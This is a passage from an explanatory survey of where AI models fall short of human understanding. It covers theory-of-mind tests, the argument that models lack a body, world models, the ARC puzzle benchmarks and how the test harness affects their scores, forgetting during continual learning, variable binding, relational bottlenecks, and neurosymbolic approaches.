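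A model that always answers "she will be wrong about it" passes every standard false-belief test. Li and colleagues built their pairs to expose this problem. A fair test would pair each story with a nearly identical one in which the character knows the truth, for example because Ana comes back early and sees Ben take the keys. It would score the model on whether it can tell the two stories apart.

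Passing a test based on a short written story is also only a small part of understanding people. Song and colleagues report that models did worse at predicting what someone will do, judging whether it was appropriate, and keeping track of who knows what during a long conversation. Most of that evidence covers models from 2023 to 2025.

The newer *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tests models with pictures and videos. On its questions about what people believe, want or feel, GPT-6 Astra got 45% right at its highest reasoning setting. Misreading someone's intention accounted for only 23% of all the models' failures on these questions. In 39% the model missed a clue, and in 22% it misidentified an object or person. The low score is therefore weak evidence that current models, given the relevant facts, cannot work out what a person believes. These questions were also among the hardest for people, who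 scored 89.1%. Guo and colleagues note that emotions and intentions can be interpreted differently in different cultures, and they treat the scores as a measure of agreement with their annotators.

### Learning without a body

Song and colleagues give most prominence to the explanation that language models have no bodies. They list gaps in models' knowledge of what objects are like (size, weight, softness), how they are arranged, how they move, and what one can do with them. A child learns such things by dropping cups, climbing on chairs and being told off, while a language model learns about them from text. Writers also tend to leave out the facts that everybody learned this way, so the text may contain the least information where the model most needs it. Anand and colleagues also name connecting knowledge to physical reality as an open limitation of language models.

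The evidence does not fit this argument neatly. Scores on SimpleBench's text questions roughly doubled in about two years, although the models still had no bodies. Wu and colleagues' models usually gave the relevant physical fact when asked directly. The missing step in the car wash question, noticing that the car must be there, requires no experience of washing a car. People born blind learn a great deal about colour and light from what others tell them, but they also have their other senses and a lifetime of handling things. Their example shows only that lacking one sense does not prevent this kind of learning.

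The argument also has a logical gap. Children learn about objects by acting on them, but it does not follow that this is the only way to learn about them, just as birds flapping their wings did not rule out aeroplanes.

The visual tests are harder to explain away, and their results are a problem for both sides of the embodiment debate. The models that failed them had trained on pictures as well as text, so adding images has not been enough. A supporter of the embodiment argument can reply that looking at photographs is still passive, whereas a child learns by moving, looking again and seeing what changes. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a typical model converts a picture once into a fixed series of tokens, while a person's eyes keep returning to it as new questions arise. They concede that a model could shift its attention among those tokens while it reasons, but their results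 suggest that current models do this poorly. On balance, the lack of a body plausibly explains why models are weak at judging space, but it is a poor explanation for their failures on written questions.

### Video, interaction and world models

Some remedies are text-based. Developers can train models further on descriptions of physical properties and spatial relations, or connect them to a physics simulator so that, before answering, a model can test whether a stack of boxes will fall. Song and colleagues describe both approaches, but a simulator is useful only if it is given a correct description of the scene, which the models in the visual tests struggle to produce.

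A more ambitious proposal is to train a network on video and on the results of actions. Such a network, often called a world model, takes a description of the current state of a scene, sometimes together with an action, and predicts the next state. Training compares the prediction with what happened, so the video needs no human labels, just as text needs none when training a language model. When actions are included, the network learns their effects, which is the second of Pearl's levels. A system can then plan by using the model to predict the results of several actions and choosing the one whose result is closest to its goal.

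Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is a modest-scale example of the method. Assran and colleagues first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict missing parts of a clip. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, paired with data on the arms' movements, so that it could predict the effects of a movement. The system picked up objects and put them down in laboratories that it had no training data from. The small share of robot data is encouraging because internet video is much easier to collect. But picking up a cup is much simpler than judging whether it is close enough to the edge of a table for a cat to knock it off.

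A network can predict video well without understanding objects, because it can learn what scenes usually look like without learning why. A direct way to check would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with video and interaction and one without, and compare them on tests such as ActiveVision and *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. There is some evidence that more visual input helps when a model answers questions. On Guo and colleagues' video questions, GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when it received up to 500 frames of each clip instead of 10.

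Zhang and colleagues call for designs and training goals that let a model go back to the image while it reasons. This addresses visual failures more directly than a world model would, since a model that loses track of a rope after two steps needs to re-examine the image before knowledge of how ropes behave can help. Neither remedy is aimed at the car wash question. A world model could correctly predict that the car will still be in the drive after its owner has walked away, but the system must first identify that prediction as one it needs.

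## Learning a new rule from little experience

People often learn new rules within minutes, such as how a friend's card game works or which switch in a rented flat controls the hot water. Reviewers have long considered this kind of learning a weakness of neural networks. In 2026 the strongest models overtook people on the best-known tests of it, but their scores don't show how much practice they needed or whether they can retain what they learn.

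### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how far the test departs from what it has practised. He argued that testers had been measuring the wrong thing by scoring systems on how well they do a task, because this skill is only the output of intelligence.

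Suppose Maria and Tom play a card game equally well, but Maria has played ten hands and Tom ten thousand. Maria learned the game far more efficiently. If she has played bridge for thirty years, her prior knowledge explains some of the difference. If a rule changes and only Maria adapts, Tom had learned something narrower than his results suggested.

Chollet argues that, given unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become excellent at a task and still generalise to almost nothing else. A test score is therefore evidence of intelligence only if the tester knows how much knowledge and practice the system had before the test. There is no common unit for comparing a person's childhood experience with a model's training data, so Chollet designed tests on which both should matter less.

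### ARC puzzles

The first of these tests was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, whose puzzles LeGris and colleagues used in their study of errors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and then another grid for the solver to change in the same way. In this small invented example, R, G and B are red, green and blue squares, and the dots are empty squares.

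| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | R · · | · · · | · G · | · · · | B · R | ? |
| Middle | · · B | · · · | · G · | · G · | · · G | ? |
| Bottom | · · · | R · B | R · · | R G · | · · · | ? |

Both examples fit the rule that coloured squares fall until something stops them. From example 1 alone, a solver might conclude that every coloured square moves to the bottom row, but the two green squares in one column of example 2 cannot both end up there. Under the falling rule, the blue square in the test grid drops to the bottom left, the green one drops to the bottom right, and the red one lands on the green.

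Real puzzles have up to 30 × 30 squares and ten colours. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles should not help. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that need several steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

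The foundation reports a human score of 100%, but this means only that at least one person solved each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average individual at 76% on the original puzzles and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation also runs an annual competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. In 2025, the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% target (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The strongest commercial models, which face no such hardware limit, score at a similar level in ARC Prize's results table, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. These four teams and the commercial models all score far above the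 average person.

### Games without instructions

In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees all the evidence at once, but in the foundation's third test the solver has to find it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games, 25 public and 110 private. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, click on a square or undo a move, but isn't told the rules, the aim or what the keys do. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

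In an imaginary game of this kind, the screen shows a white square, some grey lines, a striped tile and a yellow box. The player presses keys and finds that the square moves and the grey lines block it (exploration). The square turns yellow when it crosses the striped tile, which suggests that tiles change its colour (modelling). The box is yellow too, so the aim may be to move the square into a box of the same colour (goal-setting). On the next level the box is green, and the player works out a route that crosses the right tile first (planning). Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

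The score depends on how many actions a player takes, since somebody who tries everything needs more of them than somebody who forms a good theory early. Thinking and tool use are free. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the system took, the system's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

(The equation printed in the report squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the text sets the limit at 115%.) An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with a weight equal to the level's number, l. For a game with n levels of which the system finishes the first k, the game's score is

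E = min(Σ l, Σ l × S) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

where both sums run over the finished levels. Taking the smaller sum stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on easy ones. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels and a human baseline of 20 actions on each. A system finishes the first level in 20 actions, the second in 40 and the third in 25, then fails the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 64%, which gives (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or 22.8%. A low score can therefore come from failing levels or from using too many actions. A system that finished every level with three times the human number of actions would get 11%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, where finishing a level earns 4%.

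The human baseline for the games, like the 100% for the puzzles, should be interpreted with care. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps a game if at least two of them finish it. The baseline for a level counts only the people who completed it. It is their median number of actions, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48%. A player who finished every level with about 44% more actions than the baseline would get the same score.

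### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the ARC Prize team attributes this result to stronger logical reasoning. The table shows the best models' scores through the year. The third column is for ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The fourth is for what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it grows too long.

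| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(Fable 5.2's 97.7% almost certainly comes from an adapter, since ARC Prize lists it beside the other models' adapter scores.)

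According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also noticed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play.

Only the strongest models have made this progress. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.8% on the games, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.6%. Inferring a rule from evidence that somebody else has arranged is evidently not enough for the games. A small model can still do much better inside software built for them. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which limits hardware, with 72.56%.

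### What the harness supplies

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) first drew attention to the effect of memory. OpenAI's staff did not understand why their model failed at simple puzzles when it had won a randomised challenge in a commercial game released after its training data ended. They read its attempts and found two causes in the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

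OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thoughts, and compaction replaces an overlong record with a summary. With both on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was tested on the private games, which are harder.

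According to the same article, Chollet replied that a harness made of general settings every customer can use is fair, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He considers a harness unfair if it is software made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format.

The results from purpose-built harnesses support his view. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, using a harness that has the model keep a memory and write a working simulation of each game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 99% in a similar way with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, although they reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Developers can study the public games before building a harness for them. The foundation tested the effect of this by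 hiring researchers to design harnesses around three of the public games and then trying the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

The provider adapter is different because it contains no strategy. GPT-6 Astra's weights were the same in both of ARC Prize's runs, so it already had what it needed to infer the rules of a new game, but in the standard harness it kept losing its earlier reasoning. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. (The 99.9% came from a lower setting.) Raising the effort from medium to maximum improved Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7% without the adapter, but extra effort made no difference with it, since every setting from medium upwards gave between 98.4% and 99.9%. This is what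 one would expect if, without the adapter, the extra effort went into working out the same things again.

There is a case for the standard harness. The foundation argued in March that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help, and a model in the standard harness is allowed to write down anything. If it fails to write down something it later needs, that is the model's mistake. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2's two scores is probably a fair measure of how much such a model leaves out of its notes, which matters whenever one agent passes work to another.

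For comparing models with people, though, the adapter is the better choice, because the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves and a model with fixed weights can't retain its earlier reasoning any other way. The choice also changes the ranking of the models. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter.

### How much practice the scores conceal

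Chollet's measure depends on what experience a system had before the test, which only the developers know for commercial models. The ARC-AGI-3 report explains how practice could prepare a model even for puzzles with unique rules. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, has a program check the solutions, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the private set would be completely unfamiliar to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not.

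Its published evidence is suggestive at most. When testing Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of plain digits without mentioning ARC, and the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. So the model had seen ARC data, but the public puzzles have been online since 2019, and it could have learned their colour code without being trained on millions of imitations.

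The foundation tried to make the games harder to practise for by publishing only 25 and giving the private ones rules with little overlap. But developers had about six months between the release of the public games and Astra's result, and they could have generated imitations of these games too. It is unknown how much of the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% came from such practice. Still, a near-perfect score on hidden games with different rules is strong evidence that Astra can learn new ones, whatever training produced that ability.

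The imbalance is larger in the general training that comes before any practice on puzzles. Irie and Lake compare the trillions of words used in this training with the millions a child receives. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 7,600 years to read one trillion.

How much this matters depends on whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience. If it is prior knowledge, GPT-6 Astra learns a new game with less experience than most people do, but if it is experience, Astra has needed vastly more than any person to reach the same skill. Chollet's definition requires accounting for both prior knowledge and experience, but it gives no way to weigh a trillion words of training text against a childhood, or against the evolution that shaped a child's brain before it heard any words. Treating pretraining as prior knowledge is more useful when deciding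 whether to give a trained model an unfamiliar job. The amount of pretraining still matters for the question of whether networks learn as people do, and in fields where trillions of words do not exist.

The ARC-AGI-3 report makes a related claim, that reasoning models do well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. The claim about humans is too strong. A person who knows no medicine cannot reason far about a blood test, and the content of a problem can distort people's reasoning even in simple logic. The claim about models fits the older evidence better than the newer, in which the private games had little in common with anything published and the models were never told the score.

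A small network can learn a good deal about the rules of ARC puzzles without reading any English. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its only data were about a thousand ARC puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles, with the answers hidden. It solved 44% of the original ARC's public test puzzles. But Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, and the same network got 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a larger network, with 76 million weights, that also started from scratch and reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, but doesn't say how many puzzles it trained on. The average person does better than either network without any practice puzzles, though people have a lifetime of experience handling objects.

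### Learning that lasts

A person who learns a game can usually still play it days later, even after learning another. Neural networks have had trouble with this since the 1980s, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Irie and Lake's network switches from learning animals to learning written characters and no longer has access to the animal photographs, its performance on those photographs can drop almost to that of a network that was never given them.

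A network with only two weights can show the cause. It predicts a café bill by adding a weight for coffee and a weight for cake. In the first task it learns that coffee and cake together cost 10. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, to 5 and 5. In the second task it learns that a coffee alone costs 2. No cake appears in this task, so training changes only the coffee weight, from 5 to 2. The network now predicts 7 for coffee and cake together, instead of 10.

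Weights of 2 and 8 would have given the right answer to both, so the network had the capacity for everything it was taught. It went wrong because the second round of training scored it only on coffee, which fits Irie and Lake's view that such failures come from missing incentives.

One remedy is replay, which mixes examples from old tasks into the training for new ones. If the café network saw both orders in turn, it would settle on 2 and 8. Replay works as long as somebody has kept the old data, and Irie and Lake regard it as a way round the problem, since the learner needs an outside store. Another remedy adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In the café this would protect the coffee weight, which is exactly the one that has to change. Irie and Lake report that such penalties are not fully effective in practice. (They prefer to train networks directly to retain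 what they learn, an approach that a later section describes.)

Changing the weights causes no such trouble if the change does not have to last. The best entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights during the test, using the worked examples from the puzzles it is solving. The system does not need to remember one puzzle's rule after it moves on to the next.

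Current agents mostly avoid the problem by keeping notes instead of changing their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard using an open-weight model on a single graphics card. The agent tests a theory about a game with a few moves at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts to files, which remain when its context fills up and starts again. Its weights don't change in response to the test games. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the competition's paper prize, instead keep a complete record of what the model saw and did and let it search that record with code.

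Notes have advantages over weights. A model can write a rule down after one example, a new note does not damage an old one, and a person can read the file and delete a mistake. Notes seem to be enough for the rule of a small game.

Notes are a weaker substitute for learning that builds up over months. The model has to find the right note at the right moment, and the car wash question shows how easily a model can fail to use something it knows. Reading notes takes up context every time, while using a skill stored in the weights does not. Much of what people learn is also hard to put into words, which is why reading a description of how to ride a bicycle is not enough to learn to ride one. Notes are unlikely to correct the depth mistakes that models make with photographs, because the error arises before the model can use the note.

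The ARC results are very limited evidence about lasting learning because the test doesn't require it. A system that forgot each game as soon as it ended could score 100%. Most people finish a game in a few minutes, and the designers took care that no game would help much with another. They treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half the length of two separate solutions. The newest ARC systems therefore show that memory outside the weights can help a model complete one unfamiliar task, which is no evidence against Irie and Lake's description of continual learning as a challenge that networks have yet to overcome.

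A direct test would be more like a job, with a few hundred tasks spread over several simulated months and a limit on how much text the system could store. Later tasks would rely on skills from earlier ones, and some old tasks would return without warning. People would do the same tasks. If the system still did well on the returning tasks and learned new ones faster over time, this would show that notes can adequately replace changes to the weights, at least for skills that fit in a file.

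### The invention gap

ARC-AGI-2 is nearly exhausted, and ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize has claimed since before the mathematical proofs of 2026 that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation.

The solver of the falling-squares puzzle has to notice that squares fall, but everybody already has the idea of falling. By contrast, someone who knows only the counting numbers and has to subtract five from three must add a new kind of number, because none of the numbers they have is the answer. Astra's private shorthand and the reflection equations that Opus 5 wrote for itself during testing are new notations for old ideas, such as position and mirror symmetry.

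The organisers apparently think the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs leave the gap open. In their view, the proofs show that AI can work exhaustively through a problem once somebody has stated it formally, using the same abilities as in the games. This is disputable, because the Riemann hypothesis had defeated mathematicians for so long that its proof presumably needed something they had not thought of. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can judge whether that was a new concept or an extremely long combination of familiar ones.

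A test of invention will be harder to build than the games were. A program can mark an answer only if the designer already has the idea, and most ideas that people have had are somewhere in the models' training text. Designers could make up private concepts, but discovering a hidden concept is much the same task as playing ARC-AGI-3. Open research problems avoid this difficulty, but a test based on them would be slow and would have no baseline from ordinary people. Few people would produce a new concept in a twenty-minute session, and if nearly everyone failed the test, it could not show that people can invent and networks cannot.

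## Binding and symbols as the missing ingredient

Some researchers trace neural networks' poor recombination, need for huge amounts of data and fragility in unfamiliar situations to one cause. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks do not reliably form symbol-like entities, keep them apart and relate them to one another. An entity can be anything that a mind treats as a unit, such as an apple, a spoken word or a goal.

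### Who chased whom

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but describe different events. To tell them apart, a system must link the role of chaser to the cats in one sentence and to the dogs in the other. Linking a role to whatever fills it at the moment is called variable binding. A conventional program does this by storing a value under a name (chaser = cats). A network has only lists of numbers, called vectors, and adding them, the simplest way to combine them, loses the link. If the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1), the nouns in both sentences add up to (4, 3), and no later layer can recover who chased whom.

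Smolensky's method of multiplying role vectors by filler vectors avoids this. If the chaser's role is (1, 0) and the chased animal's role is (0, 1), "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). Each noun has the same vector in both roles, so the method also works for foxes and hens.

Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into three parts. For a photograph of a red apple beside a green pear, segregation means separating the pixels into an apple and a pear. Representation means keeping the two apart inside the network, with red attached to the apple and green to the pear. A network that records only that red, green, an apple and a pear are present cannot distinguish this photograph from one of a green apple and a red pear. Composition means using these representations to draw new conclusions, such as which fruit to hand to someone who asks for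 the red one.

Greff and colleagues blame the way ordinary networks route information, which depends mostly on an architecture and weights that stay fixed after training. They would rather give networks a built-in tendency to form entities and let them learn the symbols than attach a separate symbolic program. Such a program needs engineering for each task and a rigid interface, and the brain works without one.

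This diagnosis fits some failures better than others. The 2023 metalearning network did much better with some colours than with others, so it had apparently not separated the rule from the colours it was applied to. But a model that recommends walking to the car wash has left out the fact that the car needs to be there, which is not a binding error. Binding also does not explain why a network forgets its first task while learning its second.

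The evidence for a binding problem is strongest in vision. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), models that process images are markedly worse than people at matching features to objects when a scene is cluttered or its objects share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined why by testing the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on displays like a red L among green Ls and red Ts. The model's internal vectors for objects that share a feature partly overlap, so the objects interfere with one another. Some binding errors therefore come from reusing the same feature codes across objects. A separate code for each combination of features would prevent this interference, but the model would then have no code for a combination it had never seen, such as a purple L.

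Networks learn some binding on their own. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that several large vision models, especially DINOv2, encode whether two image patches belong to the same object, although they have no special module for objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, showed that this signal weakens as the patches get further apart, then levels off above zero. It is also weaker for large objects and separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two of different kinds. Designs that reserve a vector for each object might help, but *Lost in the Slots* (2026) points out that earlier work had not established whether the existing ones are enough to fix binding failures in practice.

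### Passing on only the relations

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) proposes building in the missing tendency to focus on relations with a relational bottleneck, meaning any mechanism that lets only the relations between items, and nothing about the items themselves, pass from perception to reasoning.

Suppose a network sees the pictures dog, cat, dog and has to learn the pattern ABA. The bottleneck compares each pair of pictures and passes on 1 if they match and 0 if they differ:

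| Pictures | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plane, car, plane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog, cat, cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reasoning part receives the same three numbers for the animals and the vehicles, so whatever it learns about one applies to the other. In a real network the comparison is usually an inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results.

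The formal statement comes from information theory. Let X be the input, Y the answer to predict and Z the compressed version of X that the network passes on. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. A good Z makes

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

as small as possible, so it discards as much of the input as it can while keeping what predicts the answer. The number β sets the balance between these two aims. A relational bottleneck restricts Z to sets of comparisons,

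R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)}, for every pair of different items i and j,

where r is a learned comparison. If R contains everything needed to predict Y, the task is relational, and the restriction shortens the search for a good Z without excluding the answer.

In the picture example, 100 possible objects and two equally likely patterns, ABA and ABB, give 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 possible inputs, or about 14.3 bits. The pattern itself is one bit. If β is 2, passing on the whole input scores 14.3 − 2 = 12.3, passing on nothing scores 0, and passing on the three comparisons scores 1 − 2 = −1, the best of the three because lower is better.

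One network with such a bottleneck, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, has separate pathways for perception and reasoning. The reasoning pathway receives only scores for how closely the current picture resembles earlier ones, not the code for the picture itself, and uses those scores to retrieve placeholders of its own. Webb and colleagues describe a test in which the network trained on five of 100 objects and then had to apply the rules to the other 95. It did well. Transformers and several other designs failed, though most of them had succeeded when all 100 objects appeared in training. Similar networks with a memory but no bottleneck needed about ten times as much training data.

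A strict bottleneck discards information that many tasks need. For example, a model can't work out from matches and mismatches alone that a car wash is useless without the car. Webb and colleagues accept that human reasoning mixes the abstract with the concrete, and they suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some other information through.

### Three ways to add symbols

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, programs or logic. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places such systems on four scales: how explicit the reasoning is, what assurances the system gives, how well people and the system can exchange knowledge (interfacing), and how much the system learns from knowledge as well as data. The options below are ordered from the loosest combination to the tightest.

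In the loosest combination of neural networks and symbolic systems, a model calls a program. It writes code or a formula, an interpreter runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. The ability to write image-processing code raised Claude Fable 5's score on the ActiveVision picture tasks from 3.5% to 50.6%. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared Scallop, a system that trains a network to turn raw input into symbols, with large models that were only prompted to do so. The prompted models closed the gap as they grew, and the largest overtook Scallop. The program is reliable, but Chiatti and colleagues warn that a model may choose the wrong tool or misread a result, and that an early mistake can spread to later steps.

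A tighter combination is a solver that searches through a formal structure, such as the possible moves in a game or steps in a proof, while a neural network suggests where to look. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the network proposes steps and lemmas, and the proof checker Lean rejects any that do not follow. *REASON* (2026) reports that AlphaGeometry, a related system for geometry, was more than twice as efficient on mathematical tasks as language models that use a chain of thought. *REASON* proposes ways to speed up systems of this kind, so the comparison helps its case. Chiatti and colleagues note that communication with these systems is one-sided. A mathematician can give AlphaProof a lemma, but AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed one of its own.

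The tightest option builds the rules into the network itself. Dong and colleagues describe Sphere Neural Networks, which represent each term of an argument as a sphere. "All roses are flowers" puts the rose sphere inside the flower sphere, and "no flowers are stones" keeps the flower and stone spheres apart. To check whether "no roses are stones" follows, the network looks for an arrangement that satisfies both premises but makes the conclusion false. No such arrangement exists, so the conclusion is valid. They report that the network, without any training data, handles syllogisms as reliably as a symbolic method. This reliability extends only to arguments that spheres can express.

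By Chiatti and colleagues' standards, nearly every leading system of 2026 is neurosymbolic, including the combination of Claude and Lean behind the Riemann proof. The label is therefore too broad to settle whether symbols need to be inside the network. Chiatti and colleagues also acknowledge that their scales are qualitative and need formal definitions and measurements.

### A solver with no network

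Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), removed the neural network to see how much it was contributing. Their program, AlexNot, tackles ARC puzzles by searching for a short program that reproduces the worked examples. "Every coloured square falls" is a shorter description of the falling-squares puzzle than a list of where each square ends up, so AlexNot would rank it higher. Its evolutionary search changes candidate programs step by step, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns.

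AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger consider this on a par with the top three entries of the 2025 competition, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The winning entry, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24%, though on a different, private set of puzzles. AlexNot and NVARC combined reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 24% and 31.53% may not come from the same puzzles.

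These scores are far below the 90% or more that the leading systems reached by December 2026. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot's advantages are its tiny cost and its readable programs. Under Chollet's definition, the low cost alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because people gave AlexNot its knowledge of patterns in advance.

### The claim that data cannot teach logic

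If training alone could never produce reliable logic, some symbolic part would be essential. Dong and colleagues argue for this limit, and the argument depends on five premises:

1. Symbolic-level reasoning means recognising every valid syllogism and finding a counterexample to every invalid one, even when the input is unlike the training data.
2. Training examples cannot distinguish all 24 valid forms.
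3. Training a network to go straight from premises to conclusion gives its parts conflicting goals. Recognising objects rewards filling in what is missing, while logic forbids adding anything.
4. Learning stops once accuracy reaches 100%.
5. No training set can include every unexpected input.

Most of the support comes from Euler Net, which takes pictures of overlapping circles as input and outputs the conclusion. It scored 99.8% on its standard test but only 56.0% on circles of random size and position. Repeated training on its own errors raised this to 97.8%. On a new test that covered every valid form, it scored 76% overall, with perfect results on eight forms and between 50% and 83.3% on the other 16. When a picture contained half a circle, the network sometimes completed the circle and used it in its reasoning.

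The second premise holds for Euler Net because "some flowers are red" fits several pictures, and its training pictures do not show which sentence was meant. In written syllogisms the wording makes this clear, and GPT-5 judged nearly all of them correctly when Dong and colleagues tested it. For text, they argue instead that a model cannot give two valid continuations a probability of 100% each, but here they confuse choosing the next sentence with judging whether an argument is valid.

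The third premise describes a real risk, but writing out the steps lets a model interpret the premises before it draws a conclusion. Dong and colleagues reply that this does not help with single-step arguments such as syllogisms. GPT-5's scores are hard to reconcile with that claim, though its faulty explanations show that it was not fully reliable.

Experiments contradict the fourth premise. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) kept training small networks long after their accuracy had levelled off. Some networks first solved the task with a statistical shortcut and developed a symbol-like mechanism only during the extra training. This is possible because training can keep raising the probability a network assigns to the right answer even after all its answers are correct.

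The fifth premise is true, but it applies to any system that has to interpret messy input, including a person. Sphere Neural Networks seem immune only because they start from statements already in logical form and never have to interpret half a circle. The argument therefore shows that a high test score cannot guarantee perfect logic, but not that training cannot produce it. It also places no limit on a trained model that uses a checker to verify its work, as the systems behind the proofs of 2026 did.

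### Symbols that nobody built in

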